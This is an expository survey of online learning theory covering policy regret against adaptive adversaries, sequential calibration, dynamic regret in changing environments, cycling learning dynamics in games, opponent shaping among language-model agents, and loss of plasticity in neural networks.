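In the consensus problem, the adversary controls only the timing of events, but a learner may face one that controls the payoffs. An oblivious adversary fixes all its moves before the interaction starts, while an adaptive one chooses each move after seeing the learner's earlier moves. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz et al., 2018) gives the weather as an example of the first and other traders on the stock market as an example of the second. A learner can achieve low regret by the usual measure against both, but this may mean very little when the adversary is adaptive.

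### Exponential weighting

Suppose a learner chooses one of *n* options in each of *T* rounds. The adversary assigns each option a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner sees all the losses after choosing. Exponential weighting, also called multiplicative weights, gives each option the weight exp(−η × its total loss so far), for some small η, and picks each option with probability proportional to its weight.

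The proof that this works follows the sum of all the weights, which starts at *n*. Let *L* be the learner's total expected loss and *L*\* the total loss of the best single option. At the end, the sum is at least exp(−η*L*\*), because the best option alone contributes that much. In a round where the learner's expected loss is ℓ, the sum changes by a factor of at most exp(−ηℓ + η²/8), so it ends at no more than *n* × exp(−η*L* + η²*T*/8). Combining the two gives

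*L* − *L*\* ≤ (log *n*)/η + η*T*/8.

With the best choice of η, the right-hand side is √((*T* × log *n*)/2). For 10 options and 10,000 rounds, it equals about 107, or about a hundredth of a unit per round.

The proof needs no assumptions about how the losses arise because it compares the learner only with the best *single* option in hindsight. No learner could keep up with the best option in each round. If a coin toss in each round decides which of two options loses 1 and which loses 0, every learner loses half the time on average, while a perfect sequence of choices loses nothing. Either fixed option also loses about half the time, but by chance the better one finishes ahead of the learner by an average of order √*T*, so no method can improve on that rate.

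The learner also has to choose at random. An adversary who could predict the choice would assign it a loss of 1 every round and give the other options 0. With two options, the learner would lose *T* over *T* rounds, while the better fixed option would lose at most *T*/2. The adversary may know the learner's probabilities, but not the outcome of the current draw.

An adaptive adversary makes learning harder if the learner has little memory. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) studies learners that cannot store a weight for each of *n* options. Against an oblivious adversary, memory that grows as a power of log(*nT*) is enough for sublinear regret over *T* rounds. Against an adaptive one, the learner needs roughly √*n* memory, or about a thousand units for a million options, because the adversary can see which options the learner has been using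 and assign high losses to them.

### An opponent that never forgives

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Suppose the learner plays 1,000 rounds against an opponent that cooperates until the learner's first defection and then defects forever.

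A learner that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 999, for a total of 1,004. Ordinary regret compares this total with what another fixed action would have earned against the moves *the opponent actually made*. The opponent defected in every round after the first, and cooperating against a defection earns nothing, so the learner's regret is zero. A learner that always cooperates earns 3,000. The opponent then cooperates in every round, and defecting against those same moves would have earned 5,000, so this learner's regret is 2,000.

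The comparison assumes that the learner could have defected in every round without the opponent noticing. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that no such situation is feasible. They also show how a learner could exploit the definition. If some action makes the opponent punish every option in the next round, repeating that action keeps regret low, since the alternatives look just as bad. They propose a different measure, policy regret:

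policy regret = (the most that any one action would have earned if played from the start, with the opponent reacting to it) − (what the learner earned)

| The learner always | Total reward | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| defects | 1,004 | 0 | 1,996 |

Against an oblivious adversary the two measures coincide, because the opponent's moves would have been the same anyway.

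Two learners who minimise ordinary regret drive each other to defect. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) calculates that each then earns 0.2 per round on the paper's scale. Two players who use tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, earn 0.6 each, but their ordinary regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

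Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that the two measures can be incompatible. In their example, a learner that has just played the same action twice earns 1/2 for repeating it and 1 for switching. If its last two actions differed, it earns 0 whatever it does. Sticking to one action earns the most over time, but its ordinary regret is about *T*/2, since switching looks better in every round. A learner can get sublinear ordinary regret only by earning almost nothing.

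They argue that such conflicts may not arise if the opponent pursues its own gain. If both players use stable methods with low ordinary regret, both also have low policy regret. A method is stable if changing the other player's last few moves has little effect on its choices on average, which is true of exponential weighting. Liu and colleagues object that assuming stability greatly limits how an opponent may adapt. The objection seems fair, because tit-for-tat depends entirely on the last move, so the theorem excludes one of the simplest ways of rewarding cooperation.

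### Why memory has to be limited

No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive opponent. The proof by Arora, Dekel and Tewari uses only the learner's first move. If there are *k* actions, the learner starts with some action *y* with a probability *p* of at least 1/*k*. The opponent sets the reward for every action to 1 in the first round. In all later rounds, it sets every reward to 0 if the learner's first action was *y*, and to 1 otherwise. Over *T* rounds, the learner's expected total reward is *p* × (*T* − 1) lower than if it had always played another action. For two actions and 1,000 rounds, that is at least 499.5. Ordinary regret is zero because all actions have the same reward in any given round.

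An opponent with unlimited memory can thus create a trap like Heaven or Hell. The unforgiving opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma also creates one, because a single defection, even as a test, permanently ends cooperation.

An opponent can defeat a particular method without holding a grudge. EXP3, a version of exponential weighting for bandit problems, has ordinary regret of at most √(7*Tk* log *k*). But an opponent can run the same calculations as EXP3 and set each option's loss equal to that option's current probability under EXP3. Arora, Dekel and Tewari report that EXP3 then ends up choosing evenly among the options and loses about 1/*k* per round. A player who stuck to one option would lose almost nothing per round in the long run, because the opponent's copy of EXP3 would learn to avoid that option.

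### Playing in blocks

Suppose instead that payoffs depend only on the learner's present action and its last *m* actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari show that a learner can then recover sublinear policy regret in a simple way:

1. Divide the *T* rounds into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than *m*.
2. At the start of each block, let an ordinary method such as EXP3 choose one action, and play it for the whole block.
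3. At the end, give the method the block's average loss as if it came from a single round.

After the first *m* rounds of a block, the opponent remembers only the learner's current action, so it reacts as if the learner had always played it. Against tit-for-tat, defecting always looks better in single rounds. In blocks of ten, however, cooperating earns 30 after a cooperative block and 27 after a block of defection, while defecting earns 14 and 10 respectively. Cooperating is therefore better even by the standard of ordinary regret.

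If the ordinary method has regret *R*(*J*) over *J* rounds, the policy regret is at most

τ × *R*(*T*/τ) + *m* × *T*/τ + τ.

The middle term covers the unsettled rounds at the start of each block, and the last covers any rounds left over at the end. Longer blocks reduce the middle term but leave the method fewer blocks to learn from. If *R* grows like √*J*, blocks of about *T*^(1/3) rounds balance these two effects, and policy regret grows like *T*^(2/3). With two options, *m* = 1 and a million rounds, the blocks are about 47 rounds long and the bound is roughly 43,000, compared with a bound of 3,100 on the ordinary regret of EXP3. Running the method does not require knowing *m*, but the bound holds only once the blocks are longer than *m*.

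The 2012 paper left open whether another method could do better. Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, prove that in general no method can do better by more than logarithmic factors, even if *m* is 1 and the learner sees every option's loss. In their construction, the loss in each round is a number attached to the learner's previous action, plus a penalty for switching. A learner that sees all the current losses therefore learns nothing about the actions it didn't take in the previous round.

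### Opponents that remind themselves

The condition on memory rules out even some opponents that remember only the last round. Consider an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma that remembers both players' last moves and cooperates only if both cooperated. If the learner defects once, the opponent defects in the next round, and because it remembers its own defection, it keeps defecting forever. *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (2011) observes that an opponent can use its own actions as reminders of the distant past, so its memory is not really bounded.

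Liu and colleagues therefore require the opponent's memory to fade. If two histories agree on the last *l* rounds, the probabilities of the opponent's next action may differ by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(*l*+1)), for some γ below 1. If γ = 1/2, an opponent that cooperates with probability 0.9 after one history must cooperate with probability at least 0.45 after any other, so it always forgives to some extent. For the same γ, if the last nine rounds agree, earlier events can change the probabilities by only about 0.1 per cent. The condition also excludes strict tit-for-tat but allows a version with enough randomness.

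Their benchmark is more demanding than a fixed action because it may respond to history and change slowly over time. They prove that sublinear regret against it is impossible unless the opponents and the benchmark itself have imperfect memories. They give a method that achieves sublinear regret under fading memory, but it relies on a subroutine that solves a hard optimisation problem, which may take too long.

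Learning can be faster if the opponent's way of reacting never changes. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) considers opponents that respond to the learner's last *m* policies by a fixed rule, in an environment the learner only partly observes. It assumes that the opponent responds similarly to similar policies and that the observations reveal enough about the hidden state. Policy regret then grows like √*T*, ignoring logarithms, and no method can achieve slower growth. The learner keeps each policy for longer and longer stretches, unless the data conflict with its model, so it rarely has to wait for the opponent to adjust. Arora extends the result to opponents whose memory fades geometrically.

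### When an adversary changes the rules of the environment

In a Markov decision process, an adversary might control the rewards (or losses), the transitions between states, or both. Jin (2023) notes in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* that existing methods keep regret to order √*T* however an adversary sets the losses, as long as the transition rules stay fixed.

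Learning is much harder when the adversary can change the transitions. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a kind of combination lock. Each episode has *H* steps, and the learner gets the high reward only by entering a secret code of *H* binary digits. The code stays the same, but the adversary relabels the intermediate states at random in every episode, so the learner can't tell whether its digits so far were right. It has to guess the whole code at once, as in a bandit problem with 2^*H* options. For 20 steps, regret stays proportional to the number of episodes until there have been about a million of them, and for 50 steps until there have been about 10^15. This happens even though the adversary doesn't react to the learner.

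More information removes this obstacle. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) lets the learner see the complete transition rules after each round, and proves a regret bound against an oblivious adversary. In an episodic task, the learner can then calculate how well every policy would have done and apply exponential weighting to the policies. Regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, but 100 states with two actions each give about 10^30 policies, too many to list.

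Other work limits the adversary. Jin's method has regret of order √*T* + *C*, where *C* measures how much the adversary interferes with the transitions. If it rewrites even one step in every episode, *C* grows in proportion to *T* and the bound is useless. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, handle this case, for which they suggest a network with one vulnerable router. If the adversary controls Λ known, consecutive steps, the regret after *K* episodes is at most about

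*H* × √(*K* × *S*³ × *A*^(Λ+1)),

compared with policies that look only at the present state. With 10 states, 2 actions, 50 steps and 2 vulnerable steps, this bound begins to say something after about 8,000 episodes. If the learner doesn't know which steps are vulnerable, regret grows like *K*^(2/3) instead.

Tian and colleagues choose a weaker benchmark, the reward the learner could guarantee against the worst possible opponent, and achieve regret of order *K*^(2/3). This benchmark suits an opponent whose interests are directly opposed to the learner's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, the guaranteed reward is 1 per round, so always defecting would meet the benchmark and earn only 1,004 in total.

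### A demon that reads the forecast

Forecasters face a similar problem. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days with a forecast of 30 per cent, and likewise for every other forecast. No deterministic forecaster can be calibrated against a demon who reads each forecast and makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below one half. It then always rains on days with a forecast of 30 per cent, for example, and every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, trace the argument to Putnam in 1963 and to Dawid's comments on a paper by Oakes.

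That paper, *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985), answered a question of Dawid's by showing that no prior can ensure calibration whatever actually happens. Dawid had proved that a Bayesian forecaster whose beliefs are consistent must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Oakes used a weaker demon that sets only the probability of rain. If the forecast *x* is at most 1/2, this probability is *x* + 1/2, and otherwise it is 1 − *x*. It therefore rains on 80 per cent of the days with a forecast of 30 per cent, and no forecast ever equals the resulting probability of rain.

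In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster can win by choosing forecasts at random. One simple method allows only the forecasts 0, 1/*N*, 2/*N* and so on up to 1. For each forecast, it keeps a balance, which is the number of rainy days that followed that forecast minus the number the forecast implied. If a forecast has a balance of zero, the method announces it. Otherwise it finds two neighbouring forecasts, the lower with a positive balance and the higher with a negative one. Such a pair exists because the balance for 0 cannot be negative and the balance for 1 cannot be positive.

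The method then picks one of the two forecasts at random, with probability proportional to the size of the other's balance. If the balance is +6 for 40 per cent and −2 for 50 per cent, it announces 40 per cent with probability 1/4 and 50 per cent with probability 3/4. Rain would worsen the first balance and improve the second, and a dry day would do the reverse. With these probabilities, the two effects nearly cancel in the sum of the squared balances, so nature can do little harm either way. If the grid is made finer as the sequence gets longer, the average error goes to zero.

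Randomizing the forecast works only if the adversary cannot see the draw before choosing the outcome, as with the random coins in consensus. An adversary that saw the draw would send rain after a forecast of 40 per cent and sunshine after 50 per cent, making both balances worse. The assumption is safe for rainfall, but it fails for a published forecast of a bank run, because depositors can read it before they decide whether to withdraw their money.

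Calibration also takes longer to achieve than low regret. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, measure calibration error by adding up the absolute balances over all forecasts. Foster and Vohra's bound of order *T*^(2/3) on this total was the best known for more than two decades. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) lowered the exponent by an unspecified amount, and Dai and Fishelson lower it to about 0.663. The 2024 paper also proves that even an oblivious adversary can force an error of order *T*^0.54389, so a rate of √*T* is impossible. For smooth calibration error, a more lenient measure, √*T* is the best possible rate, according to *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026).

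### What calibration is worth

The forecaster in Foster and Vohra's theorem needs no knowledge of the weather, so calibration is doubtful evidence of expertise. Foster and Hart (2023) illustrate the problem with an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster correctly alternates between 100 and 0 per cent, while another always says 50 per cent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide when to take an umbrella. Average squared error does distinguish them, since it is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

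Vovk and Shafer treat a test as a sceptic who bets against the forecasts, and a forecaster passes if the sceptic does not become infinitely rich. They prove that random forecasts can pass any given battery of tests, provided that the sceptic reveals each bet, as a function of the forecast, before the forecaster moves. For them, probabilities get their meaning from resisting such bets. But the theorem also implies that someone who knows nothing about a process can pass any test announced in advance, so passing even many such tests cannot show that a forecaster understands the process.

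The random method also conflicts with the idea that forecasts report beliefs. Dawid noted that a Bayesian forecaster who adjusts new forecasts to make up for past miscalibration is no longer consistent. The random method makes such adjustments every day, and whether it announces 40 or 50 per cent depends on a draw unrelated to the weather.

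## Environments that keep changing

Rewards can change even without an opponent, for example when customers' tastes shift. Ordinary regret is then a poor measure because it compares the learner with a single fixed option. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 in the first half of a run and 0 in the second, while another does the reverse. Either option alone collects only half of the possible reward, so a learner with no regret may also collect only half.

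### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

Dynamic regret is the sum, over all steps, of the difference between the expected reward of the best option at that step and the expected reward of the option the learner chose.

No algorithm can keep this low if rewards may change arbitrarily. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) therefore limits the total change. The largest change in any option's expected reward at each step, summed over *T* steps, may be at most *V*, the variation budget. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a budget of 3 allows three jumps from one extreme to the other, or 300 changes of 0.01. The environment fixes all changes in advance, like an oblivious adversary.

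For a fixed number of options, Besbes and colleagues prove that every learner has a worst-case dynamic regret of at least order *V*^(1/3) × *T*^(2/3). The proof constructs a hard environment:

1. Divide the *T* steps into blocks of *B* steps. In each block, one option, picked at random, succeeds with probability 1/2 + ε and the others with probability 1/2. What the learner found out in earlier blocks is now worthless.
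2. Telling a success rate of 1/2 + ε from 1/2 takes about 1/ε² tries. If ε is about 1/√*B*, the block ends before the learner can reliably identify the good option, so it loses about ε × *B* = √*B* per block.
3. There are *T*/*B* blocks, so the total loss is about *T*/√*B*. Shorter blocks increase this loss, but each new block uses up ε of the budget. The shortest blocks that the budget allows have about (*T*/*V*)^(2/3) steps, and the loss is then *V*^(1/3) × *T*^(2/3).

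For a million steps, and leaving out constants, the orders of magnitude are as follows.

| Variation budget | Block length | Advantage of the good option | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| no change | – | – | 1,000 |
| constant (*V* = 1) | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| *V* = √*T* = 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| *V* = *T* | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

The first row shows the usual √*T* regret for a stationary bandit problem. In the second row, the extra regret comes from many small changes. A single jump of size 1 uses the same budget, but a learner that knows there will be only a few jumps can keep its regret to order √*T*.

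Besbes and colleagues note that if the budget *V* grows in proportion to *T*, so does the regret, and no learner can be nearly optimal in the long run. This happens, for instance, if expected rewards follow a random walk. If *V* grows more slowly, like *T*^β with β below 1, the best achievable regret grows like *T*^((2+β)/3), which is sublinear. The average regret per step can therefore go to zero if the environment changes less and less per step, but not if it keeps changing at a steady pace.

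### Restarts and sliding windows

A learner in a changing environment has to forget old observations. They reduce the noise in its estimates, but they may no longer describe the environment accurately.

The simplest remedy is to restart from scratch at regular intervals. Besbes and colleagues do this with the bandit method EXP3. In a block of *B* steps, EXP3 loses about √*B* compared with the best single option. If rewards change by a total of *v* during the block, the option that was best at the start trails the current best by at most 2*v* at any step. Over all blocks, the regret is therefore at most about

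*T*/√*B* + 2*V* × *B*.

Blocks of about (*T*/*V*)^(2/3) steps balance the two terms, and the result matches the lower bound up to a factor logarithmic in the number of options.

Besbes and colleagues also simulated the method with two options over 3,000 to 40,000 steps. With a constant budget, regret grew like *T*^0.70, close to the predicted *T*^0.67. With a budget proportional to √*T*, it grew like *T*^0.92 instead of the predicted *T*^0.83. They read these results as support for the theory, but regret grew faster than predicted at every budget they tried, perhaps because the runs were short.

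A sliding window forgets gradually by using only the last *w* observations. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, analyse this for rewards that depend linearly on *d* features of the chosen option. Ignoring logarithms, regret is at most of order

*w* × *V* + *d* × *T*/√*w*.

The first term comes from outdated observations and the second from having too few. For fixed *d*, the best window length is again of order (*T*/*V*)^(2/3).

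### Detecting changes and counting switches

A learner can also keep what it knows until it detects a change. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) takes this approach and counts only *S*, the number of times a different option becomes the best. The algorithm keeps a set of options that may still be the best and chooses among them at random. It moves an option to a "bad" set once another has clearly done better, and starts again when no good options remain.

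The algorithm keeps testing the bad options, since one of them may have improved. Detecting an advantage of ε takes about 1/ε² tries, so the algorithm runs long, sensitive tests less often than short, crude ones. With two options and a million steps, it initially starts a test of about four tries once every 2,800 steps on average, and one of about 16,000 tries once every 181,000 steps. For *K* options, its regret is at most of order √(*K* × *T* × (*S* + 1)), ignoring logarithmic factors, and it doesn't need *S* as an input.

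Neither way of measuring change is always better. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.9 while another alternates between 0.1 and 0.2 every step. Over a million steps, the total variation is about 100,000, which gives a bound of roughly 460,000. But the best option never changes, so the bound based on *S* is only about 1,400. Now suppose two options' rewards differ by 0.001 and the options swap rewards every ten steps. There are about 100,000 switches, and the bound based on *S* is around 450,000, but no learner can lose more than 1,000.

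### Not knowing how much will change

Both the restart interval and the window length depend on *V*, which is rarely known. Suppose the window is set to 10,000 steps, which suits a budget of 1, but the true budget is 100. With *d* = 1 and a million steps, the first term of Cheung and colleagues' bound is a million, so the bound is useless. With the right window of about 460 steps, each term would be about 46,000.

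Cheung and colleagues address this with a second bandit algorithm, which picks a window length for each block of steps and treats the reward earned in that block as the reward for its choice. Regret is then of order *V*^(1/4) × *T*^(3/4), which is sublinear whenever *V* is. However, for a constant budget and a million steps, it is about 32,000 instead of 10,000.

Wei and Luo removed most of this extra loss in 2021. Wang (2022), in *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback*, explains their method, which runs copies of an optimistic learner over randomly scheduled intervals of many different lengths. The method restarts if a fresh copy earns clearly more than the current estimate of the best possible reward, which means something has improved, or if rewards fall clearly short of the learner's predictions, which means something has become worse. It achieves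 the optimal *V*^(1/3) × *T*^(2/3), up to logarithms, without knowing *V*. Wang extends the result to choices from a continuous range, such as prices, provided that the reward is a smooth function with a single, well-defined peak.

### The price of staying alert

Zhang (October 2026) showed in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* that knowing the budget in advance can help a great deal when rewards have little noise, although Wei and Luo's result might suggest otherwise. When there is no noise, one try reveals an option's current reward. If rewards are known not to change, a learner can try each option once and then stay with the best. If the total change is known to be at most *V*, it can permanently discard any option that trails the best by more than 2*V*. Without a known bound, it has to keep checking every option.

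Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two options whose rewards have no noise. The familiar option always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 1/4, but at some unknown time its reward may jump to 3/4. The learner cannot detect the jump by choosing the familiar option, so it must occasionally try the other one. Before the jump, each try earns 1/4 less than the familiar option would. After the jump, each step with the familiar option earns 1/4 less than the other would. The table compares learners that spread their tries at random over a million steps.

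| Expected number of tries | Loss if nothing changes | Average loss while the jump goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3.5 | about 18,000 |
| 100 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 250 |

The product of the two losses is always about 62,500. Zhang proves that no method can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor, and that more than about √*T* tries are not worthwhile. The same trade-off applies if the improvement is only temporary.

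Zhang also compares a single method with methods that know the budget. Ignoring constants, a learner that knows the budget loses about 1 over a million steps if nothing changes, and about 1,000 if there is one jump. The product of these losses is 1,000, but for a single method that has to handle both cases, the product must be of order *T*, or a million. In at least one case, its loss is therefore about 32 times, or *T*^(1/4) times, that of the learner that knows the budget. With *A* options, the factor is of order (*T*/*A*)^(1/4). It is unknown whether any method can keep the loss within this factor in all noise-free environments.

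### Why exploration must not fade

Exploring with probability 1/*t* at step *t* is enough in a stationary bandit problem, but it produces only about 14 exploratory choices in the first million steps (first row of the table).

Suppose a learner has two options, and the one it has been neglecting becomes the better one at step 1,000,000. The probability that the learner has still not tried it since the change is 1/2 at step 2,000,000 and 1/10 at step 10,000,000. If the improvement lasts, the learner eventually tries the option with probability one. But if the best option changes every thousand steps, the chance of exploring even once before the next change is about 0.1 per cent, and it keeps shrinking. A constant exploration rate avoids this problem but causes a loss that never goes away.

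Averaging over all past observations causes a similar delay. Suppose an option has paid 0.8 on average over a million plays and then drops to 0.2, while an alternative pays 0.5. The option's overall average stays above 0.5 for another million plays. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the estimate falls below 0.5 after about seven plays, but the convergence theorem for Q-learning does not cover constant learning rates.

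### Two learners going in circles

Other learners are a common source of change, since the payoffs of the rest change whenever one learner improves. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, both show heads with probability 1/2.

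*Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013) studies players who continually adjust their probabilities in the direction that raises their own expected payoff. In matching pennies, let α be the matcher's probability of playing heads and β the other player's. Then α changes at the rate 4β − 2 and β at the rate 2 − 4α. If α starts at 60 per cent and β at 50 per cent, the probabilities go through the following cycle.

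| Matcher's heads | Other player's heads | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | The other player moves towards tails to avoid matches |
| 50% | 40% | The matcher follows towards tails |
| 40% | 50% | The other player moves back towards heads |
| 50% | 60% | The matcher follows towards heads, and the cycle starts again |

The distance from the equilibrium stays constant because the two rates cancel in the derivative of the squared distance. Each player earns an average of 0 over a full cycle, the same as at the equilibrium. Singh, Kearns and Mansour prove that in every two-player, two-action game, either the strategies converge to an equilibrium or the average payoffs converge to those of an equilibrium.

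Ordinary regret per step goes to zero here because any fixed choice would also have earned 0 on average. Dynamic regret per step does not, because a matcher who always gave the best reply to the other player's current probabilities would earn about 0.13 per step on this circle.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, prove that such cycling is widespread. They study games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, with both players using continuous-time learning methods from a family that includes exponential weighting. If some equilibrium uses every action with positive probability, then from almost every starting point the players return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. Their average regret still shrinks at the fast rate of 1/*t*, so low regret does not imply that behaviour settles down.

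Real learners move in separate steps rather than continuously. According to *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019), the quantity that stays constant in continuous time then slowly grows, so the players drift away from the equilibrium. In matching pennies with a step size of 0.025, the squared distance grows by 1 per cent per step, so the distance itself doubles in about 139 steps.

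The extra-gradient method makes a small change that reverses the drift. Each player takes a trial step, then uses the payoffs there to make the real step from the original position. With the same step size, the distance halves in about 139 steps. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) notes that this method and a related "optimistic" one converge in games of pure conflict, while several variants of exponential weighting do not.

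Whether cycling matters depends on whether the average strategy or the current one will be used. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of fictitious play, in which each player plays the best reply to how often the other has chosen each move. In matching pennies, the average strategies approach the equilibrium, but the current strategy is always a definite choice of heads or tails, which an informed opponent could beat every time. Someone who trains a program this way and keeps only its latest version therefore keeps the most exploitable one.

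### Anticipating the other learner

The extra-gradient method helps when both players use it. A single player can instead try to predict and steer how the other learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tests this with two copies of a small language model. One copy, the naive learner, updates after every episode of 20 rounds and treats its opponent as fixed. The other, the shaper, sees a running count of past outcomes and updates only after five episodes, so its training rewards it for how its play affects the other's learning.

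| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In matching pennies, the shaper won about 199 rounds out of 200, although both sides of the coin still came up equally often. Giving a naive learner more information about past rounds did not produce such results. In the stag hunt, where both players do best if they coordinate, the naive learner benefited as much as the shaper. These experiments used one small model and simple games, and they provide no guarantee against an opponent that learns differently.

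Two players that try to shape each other's behaviour can end up cooperating. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, half of the time against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. The agents had to work out from the opponent's moves whom they were facing, and they learned to cooperate. When they trained only against each other, or knew the opponent's identity from the start, they ended up defecting. Weis and colleagues explain that an agent that adapts during a game can be extorted, and that two agents trying to extort each other push each other towards cooperation.

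## Learners that lose the ability to change

Exploring forever helps only if the learner can still use what it finds. A Q-learning table with a constant learning rate always can, because the rule for changing an entry is the same after a million updates as after one. Neural networks can gradually lose this ability, even when the opportunities to learn from the environment stay the same.

### Loss of plasticity

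A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a signal to the next layer. Training starts from small random weights. A method called gradient descent then repeatedly shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the current error. Psychologists noticed around 2000 that networks can become worse at learning after long training. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested this systematically with modern methods in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024).

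Their main test uses photographs from 1,000 classes. Each task uses a different pair of classes, such as cats and houses. The network trains on 1,200 images to tell the two apart, then classifies 200 new ones. The tasks don't get harder, so falling accuracy means that the network is learning less well. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88 per cent of the new images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did at best slightly better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers. Forgetting cannot explain this decline, because each test covered only the current task.

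In a second test, a network learned to distinguish five classes, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but it fell behind after 40 classes and finished with 5 per cent lower accuracy.

Plasticity can disappear even in a stable environment. Dohare and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk on a floor with constant friction. Its performance improved for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million time steps the robot failed in every episode. The robot's data changed even on this constant floor, because they depended on its own changing behaviour.

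### Dead units, large weights and falling rank

Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside networks that lose plasticity. One is that many units die. A common kind of unit outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If this happens for every example the network sees, small changes to the unit's incoming weights have no effect on the error, so gradient descent doesn't change them. In one experiment, up to a quarter of the units died over 800 tasks, and a dead unit in the first layer could never recover, which made it a trap inside the learner itself.

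The weights also grow. Large weights can make the error very sensitive to changes in some directions and almost insensitive in others, which slows gradient descent.

Finally, the units become redundant. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the shares of a layer's activity that lie along independent directions. The effective rank is

exp(−(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …)).

With four equal shares, the effective rank is 4. With shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent, it is about 1.2, so the four units together contribute little more than one unit could. A network in this state has few different signals to build on when a new task begins.

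These changes are only a partial explanation. Dropout, which randomly silences units during training, made the loss of plasticity worse, although all three measures looked much the same as in ordinary training. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues point instead to the shape of the error surface. They find that, before a network fails on a new task, the surface has lost most of its meaningful directions of curvature, which makes gradient descent ineffective.

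### Resetting the least useful units

The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, continual backpropagation, adds a small random change to ordinary training:

1. Track how much each unit contributes to the next layer, based on the size of its output and its outgoing weights.
2. Occasionally give the least useful unit new random incoming weights, and set its outgoing weights to zero so that the network's present output hardly changes.
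3. Protect the new unit from another reset for a while, since it starts with no measured usefulness.

In the test with 100 classes, resetting about one unit per 200 updates in a layer of 512 eliminated the loss of plasticity. Pulling all weights towards zero also helped in many cases, as did Shrink and Perturb, which also adds random noise to the weights. Dohare and colleagues write that such methods maintain plasticity "apparently indefinitely". The word "apparently" is necessary because a finite experiment, here 5,000 tasks, cannot establish a liveness property.

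Later experiments show that no single remedy suits every network. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found that an earlier method, resetting inactive units, helped moderately with images but did poorly with language. Shrink and Perturb worked well with language, though it was unreliable with images. *FIRE* (2026) reports that resetting a whole language model works badly because the model loses more from forgetting everything than it gains in plasticity. The partial reset it proposes worked better.

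### Gradual change and larger models

Liu and Mou argue that the usual tests exaggerate the problem because each task replaces the last one abruptly. In one of their tests, a network had to memorise a new set of random labels for images in each task. Its accuracy fell from 100 per cent to chance within 50 tasks when the labels changed abruptly, but stayed nearly perfect when they changed in small steps. Their explanation is that a small change only slightly moves the valley in the loss where the network sits, so gradient descent can follow it, whereas an abrupt change can leave the network near a poor local minimum. They prove that gradient descent can keep up if the changes are small enough and the network starts near the bottom of a well-shaped valley.

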